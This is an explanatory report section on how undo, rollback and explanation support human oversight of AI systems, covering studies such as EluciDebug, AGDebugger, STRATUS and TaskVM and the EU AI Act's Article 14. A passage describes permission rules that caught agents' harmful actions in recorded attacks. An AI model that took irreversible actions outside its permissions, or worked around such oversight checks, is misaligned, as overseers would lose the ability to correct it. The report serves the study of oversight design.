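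The tendency to agree with the machine probably carries over to supervising a collective, where agreeing mostly means leaving the group alone. That is wise only if the group usually chooses well. Suppose operators judge the group's choices in hard decisions with the same *H* and *F* as in the invented example above. For the consensus model, which was right 64% of the time on its own, more information would raise the share of correct judgements from 79% to 82%. For the older model, which was right only 7% of the time, it would lower the share from 67% to 62%. Real operators would probably learn to distrust a collective that was nearly always wrong, which would reduce the harm.

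An adviser and a collective differ most in timing. The Recommender's plan did not change while participants read about it, and they could reject it completely by picking the other vehicle. A collective keeps recruiting while its operator reads, so a long explanation may be out of date before the operator finishes it. Slow links make this worse. In a pilot test for the browser study, 20 people working alone felt little discomfort when the picture updated at least every half second, but couldn't ignore gaps of two seconds or more.

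Participants reading about the Recommender also did not have to judge their own influence, because its advice was the same whatever they had done before. In the drone task, support for a site partly reflects the operator's earlier commands, so an accurate explanation of the collective's reasoning could still mislead the operator. For example, an operator could take "Most drones favour site 8" as independent evidence for the site, even after sending the first 30 of them there.

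Finally, participants in the adviser experiments found out after each mission whether they and the adviser had been right. This feedback may be how they learned to use the fuller display, which in Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment helped only in the last block. An operator of a collective gets no such feedback on a command, and so may learn much less from experience alone. In training, a simulator could provide that feedback by replaying the decision without the command.

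## Reversal and explanation combined in software and in teams of AI agents

Software users can often replay a decision to find out what a command changed, which the operator of a real collective cannot do. Some programs both explain what a system did and let users undo their own changes to it.

### Correcting a program that sorts messages

*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed a two-way exchange in which a learning program explains why it made a prediction and the user corrects the explanation. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) turned this into design principles and tested them. Under these principles, explanations should be accurate and complete without overwhelming the user. Users should be able to make corrections within the explanation itself, and the program should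 always take them into account, show their effects however small, and make them easy to reverse. Kulesza and colleagues recommend reversibility because a user's correction can make the predictions worse, and because people who can easily undo a correction may experiment more and learn from it.

Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an e-mail program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. For each message, it shows which words led to the prediction and how much each one counted. Users can label messages, add or remove words, and drag a bar to make a word more or less important for a topic. An undo button reverses changes to the words, with no limit on how far back the user can go.

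The program estimates how likely a word is in messages about a topic as

probability = (*p* + *F*) / (*P* + *T*),

where *F* is how often the word occurs in the topic's training messages and *T* is the total for all words the program uses. The program adds a small number *p*, normally 1, to each word's count so that no probability is zero, and *P* is the sum of these additions. Dragging a word's bar upwards increases its *p*.

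Suppose the program uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in each topic, and every word's *p* starts at 1. "Goalie" occurs four times in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones, so its probability is 5/50, or 0.10, for hockey and 1/50, or 0.02, for baseball. If a user raises its *p* for hockey to 11, its hockey probability rises to 15/60, or 0.25, as intended. But the larger denominator also lowers the hockey probability of every other word. "Team", which occurs four times in each topic, was neutral at 0.10 for both. Its hockey probability falls to 0.083, so it now counts slightly towards baseball.

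Because users are unlikely to guess this side effect, EluciDebug puts green and red arrows next to every figure that the last action raised or lowered, and a grey background behind every message whose predicted topic changed. The drone displays had no comparable feature. EluciDebug's predictions change only when the user does something, so it can attribute each change to the user and undo actions exactly.

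In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience spent 30 minutes trying to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. The program started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants used the full version, and 37 used one in which they could only label messages. The table gives the averages. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the program puts messages in a folder where they don't belong or leaves out ones that do.

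| | Labels only | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Accuracy at the end | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy recalculated with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Test of understanding, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Participants with the full version made their program more accurate with far fewer labels, and each action they took improved it about twice as much. The recalculation reversed this result because it ignored their changes to the words, and the other group had labelled almost four times as many messages. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that plain labelling may be better when labels are quick to provide, and that correcting the explanation may be better when examples are scarce.

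The gain in understanding is probably smaller than it looks. For the test, the group with the full version received a sheet listing the important words, much like the list in the program. Most of their lead came from questions about words that a person would not naturally connect with the topic. On questions about folder size, which the program also took into account and explained, they scored only 1.8 out of 8.

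The experiment did not isolate reversibility, because the simpler version lacked the explanations and the controls for changing words as well as the undo button. Kulesza and colleagues do not report how often anyone pressed the button. The participants might have done just as well without it, since they could also drag a bar back by hand.

### Sending a team of AI agents back to an earlier point

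An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, that allow it to act as well as write. Several agents can work as a team by sending one another messages. AGDebugger, which Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built for developers of such teams, lets a person intervene in four steps:

1. View: the person reads the agents' messages and can pause the team or let it handle one message at a time.
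2. Return: the program saves every agent's state before it delivers each message, so the person can send the whole team back to any of those points.
3. Edit: the person rewrites the message at that point, or leaves it alone to see what happens on a second try.
4. Compare: the team continues from there in a new session, and an overview shows the sessions as columns side by side, with a mark where they split.

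In one task, five agents had to find out which New York Yankee had the most walks in 1977 and how many at bats (turns at batting) he had that season. The agent in charge told the browsing agent to identify the player from a table, and the team gave a wrong answer after 71 messages. One participant went back and told the browsing agent to sort the table by walks and then read off the top row.

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger with people from Microsoft who had worked with language models. In the first part, six people looked for errors in two failed runs, once with the full tool and once with a version without the reset or the overview. They described the errors equally well with both versions, though five of the six preferred the full one. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about ten reading before they edited anything, so they had little time to benefit from the reset.

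In the second part, eight people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one team to the right answer, and two succeeded. Participants made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific. They rated the reset 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, and sending messages and the overview 4.1 each. Because no one worked without the reset, this part did not test whether it helped them succeed.

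### Why a different result proves little

A rerun can give a different answer even if nobody changes anything, so a different answer after an edit may not be due to the edit. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and one different word early on may lead the team to a different website. The checkpoint is also only approximate. For the browsing agent, AGDebugger saves the address of the page and the position on it, but not the state of the page's own programs, and the website may have changed since.

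Suppose a team gets the right answer in 20% of unedited reruns from a certain point. A developer who tries five useless edits, once each, then has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵) and may well keep the edit used in that run. To tell whether an edit helps, the developer would have to run both versions several times. Eight successes in ten with the edit and two in ten without it would be good evidence that it helps, but a difference of five in ten to two in ten could easily be chance.

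Users can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an edit failed, because its effect may not appear until several messages later. Epperson and colleagues' participants were often unsure whether an edit had done anything, and one eventually gave the agents an instruction in capital letters. Both people who succeeded had edited messages near the beginning. The researchers think later edits have less effect because the model still receives all the earlier messages and may give them more weight.

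Still, AGDebugger's users are better off than the operator of a drone collective because they can repeat the experiment, as long as the agents have not changed anything outside the program.

### What lies outside a checkpoint

An agent that only reads web pages can start again with little harm. In a hypothetical case involving an agent that also takes actions, a user asks it to update a project's budget and inform the client.

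| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The program saves a checkpoint of the project folder and the agent's memory |
| 10:01 | The agent enters a total of €5,000 in the budget file instead of €50,000 |
| 10:02 | The agent e-mails the total to the client |
| 10:04 | A colleague adds a paragraph to the budget file |
| 10:06 | The user notices the mistake and restores the checkpoint |

Restoring the checkpoint removes the wrong total, but it also removes the colleague's paragraph, because the file is inside the checkpoint. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, reproduced this problem with small text files. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text exactly and erased whatever another person had added since. Merging the two versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, and left the conflict for someone to resolve if the same passage had changed in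 both. In a similar test with a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had added to it. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the original would not have revealed the loss.

The checkpoint does not cover the e-mail. The user can send a correction, which is compensation, but the client has already seen the figure. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify messages to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete them afterwards.

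Restoring the agent's memory also erases its record of the e-mail. If the user then tells it to try again, the client may receive two messages with different totals and no explanation. The rollback should therefore preserve a record of what has left the system. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns the agent and its environment to the same earlier moment but keeps a memory of previous attempts, so that the agent can use what it learned from them.

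The word "rollback" can hide these differences. *PrecogUI* (2026), which deals with agents that operate apps through the screen, distinguishes between pressing "back", restarting the task and restoring a saved state, and does not claim to undo effects outside the device. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, separates correcting the agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an external effect such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any of the three, and undoing external effects is the rarest.

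People cannot count on agents to make up for this by correcting themselves. According to *Lost in Recovery* (2026), current agents that operate computers lack both the tendency and the ability to recover from their errors unaided.

### Undo and retry in cloud computing

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, made undo part of the way a team of agents works. STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services without a human operator. It scores how bad the situation is by adding up alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines, each with its own weight. The repairing agent then proceeds as follows:

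1. It records the state of the system.
2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands while no other agent may change anything.
3. If the score is no worse than at the start, the changes stay. If it is worse, or the system has crashed, another agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.
4. If the fault remains, the team tries a new plan, up to nine times.

The system evaluates a plan only after it is complete. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. Pressing undo when the score first rose would have stopped a good repair, much as an operator can disturb a swarm by sending the next command before the swarm has settled. In another example, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 30, and undoing the update brings it back to 15.

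To keep undo possible, STRATUS rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For instance, if an agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup disk instead. The agent with the budget could similarly save the e-mail as a draft for the user to send.

Chen and colleagues tested undo by removing it. The table shows the results for 13 problems with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

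| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Retries from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo before each retry | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying without undo hardly helped, because the failed attempts had made things worse. This is more direct evidence for undo than any of the experiments with human operators provides, although it comes from only 13 problems. But undo helps only if the agent or person using it can think of something better to try. With two weaker models, the complete system solved only three of the 13 problems.

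The guarantee that STRATUS never leaves a system worse off depends on the score, so a plan that lost customers' data without setting off an alert would pass. The guarantee also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no one else changes the system in the meantime. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, especially where a service interacts with the outside world. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the evidence for practices of this kind comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

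### Showing people what they can still take back

TaskVM gives the user an undo control and information about what the undo will do, whereas STRATUS uses undo only internally. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) designed TaskVM for agents that work across several apps and describe it in *Task-State Governance*. If a user wants to postpone a briefing by a day, the screen shows the new date, the facts that must stay the same (such as a flight booking), and the current calendar entry. A separate program checks the apps' screens instead of relying on the agent's report that it has finished.

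TaskVM marks each of the agent's actions as reversible, open to compensation or irreversible. Before a rollback, it lists the steps it would restore and warns about effects it cannot repair automatically. In the budget case, such a system could warn the user that a rollback would not unsend the e-mail.

Yang and colleagues had 37 people use both TaskVM and a chat interface, replaying recorded runs so that the agent achieved the same results in each. With TaskVM, participants felt significantly more able to recover from problems and trusted the agent more. In a follow-up, 14 of them gave a live agent their own tasks, used the recovery controls and asked for more.

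Holding the results constant made the comparison of people's impressions fairer, but it prevented the study from showing whether TaskVM leads to better outcomes. The increase in trust is also hard to judge, because the agent was no more reliable. The study did not separate the effects of the two strategies, because the chat interface lacked both TaskVM's view of the apps and its labels for recovery.

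### How often agents do something irreversible

Labels like TaskVM's matter more if agents often do things that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions of agents running on the company's Claude models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Of all the calls, about 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

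Although few calls are irreversible, a task with many calls can still include one. If irreversible calls were spread evenly across tasks, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are surely not spread evenly. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files dozens of times without doing anything irreversible, while an agent that answers customers may take an irreversible action with every message.

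Claude itself assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. They found that Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Some of the actions may also have been tests with no real effect.

Waghmare and Sufi report a much higher irreversible share, 21.5%, because they counted the tools available to agents instead of how often agents used them. They put 115 of 536 tools in the irreversible class and 333 in the lowest class, which covers read-only tools. An agent may use a tool for reading files hundreds of times and one for sending payments once. The labels are drafts made with AI help. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help. He agreed with 75 and thought 67 should be in a higher class, so the true share could be larger.

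A designer could use such classes to decide when an agent must ask for permission. Waghmare and Sufi applied theirs to recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs and compared them with a simple rule of asking before any action that changes something. They had hoped for fewer interruptions, but the agent would have asked about 1.6 times per run under either rule. Their rule caught the harmful action in all 29 recorded attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while the simple rule caught 18. The whole improvement came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak of data the agent had already read.

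As people gain experience with an agent, they seem less likely to require it to ask permission before acting. In Anthropic's coding tool, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. If people increasingly step in after the agent has acted, it matters more whether they can still undo what it did.

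### A legal duty to make reversal possible

European law will require both reversal and explanation in some form. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output of the high-risk AI system". They must also be able to monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

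The article mentions reversing the output but not its consequences. Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses someone a home loan, and an employee changes the refusal to an approval a week later. That reverses the output, even if the applicant has lost the house by then. On a literal reading, a system could meet this part of the duty with a control that restores very little.

The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For systems built into products, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.
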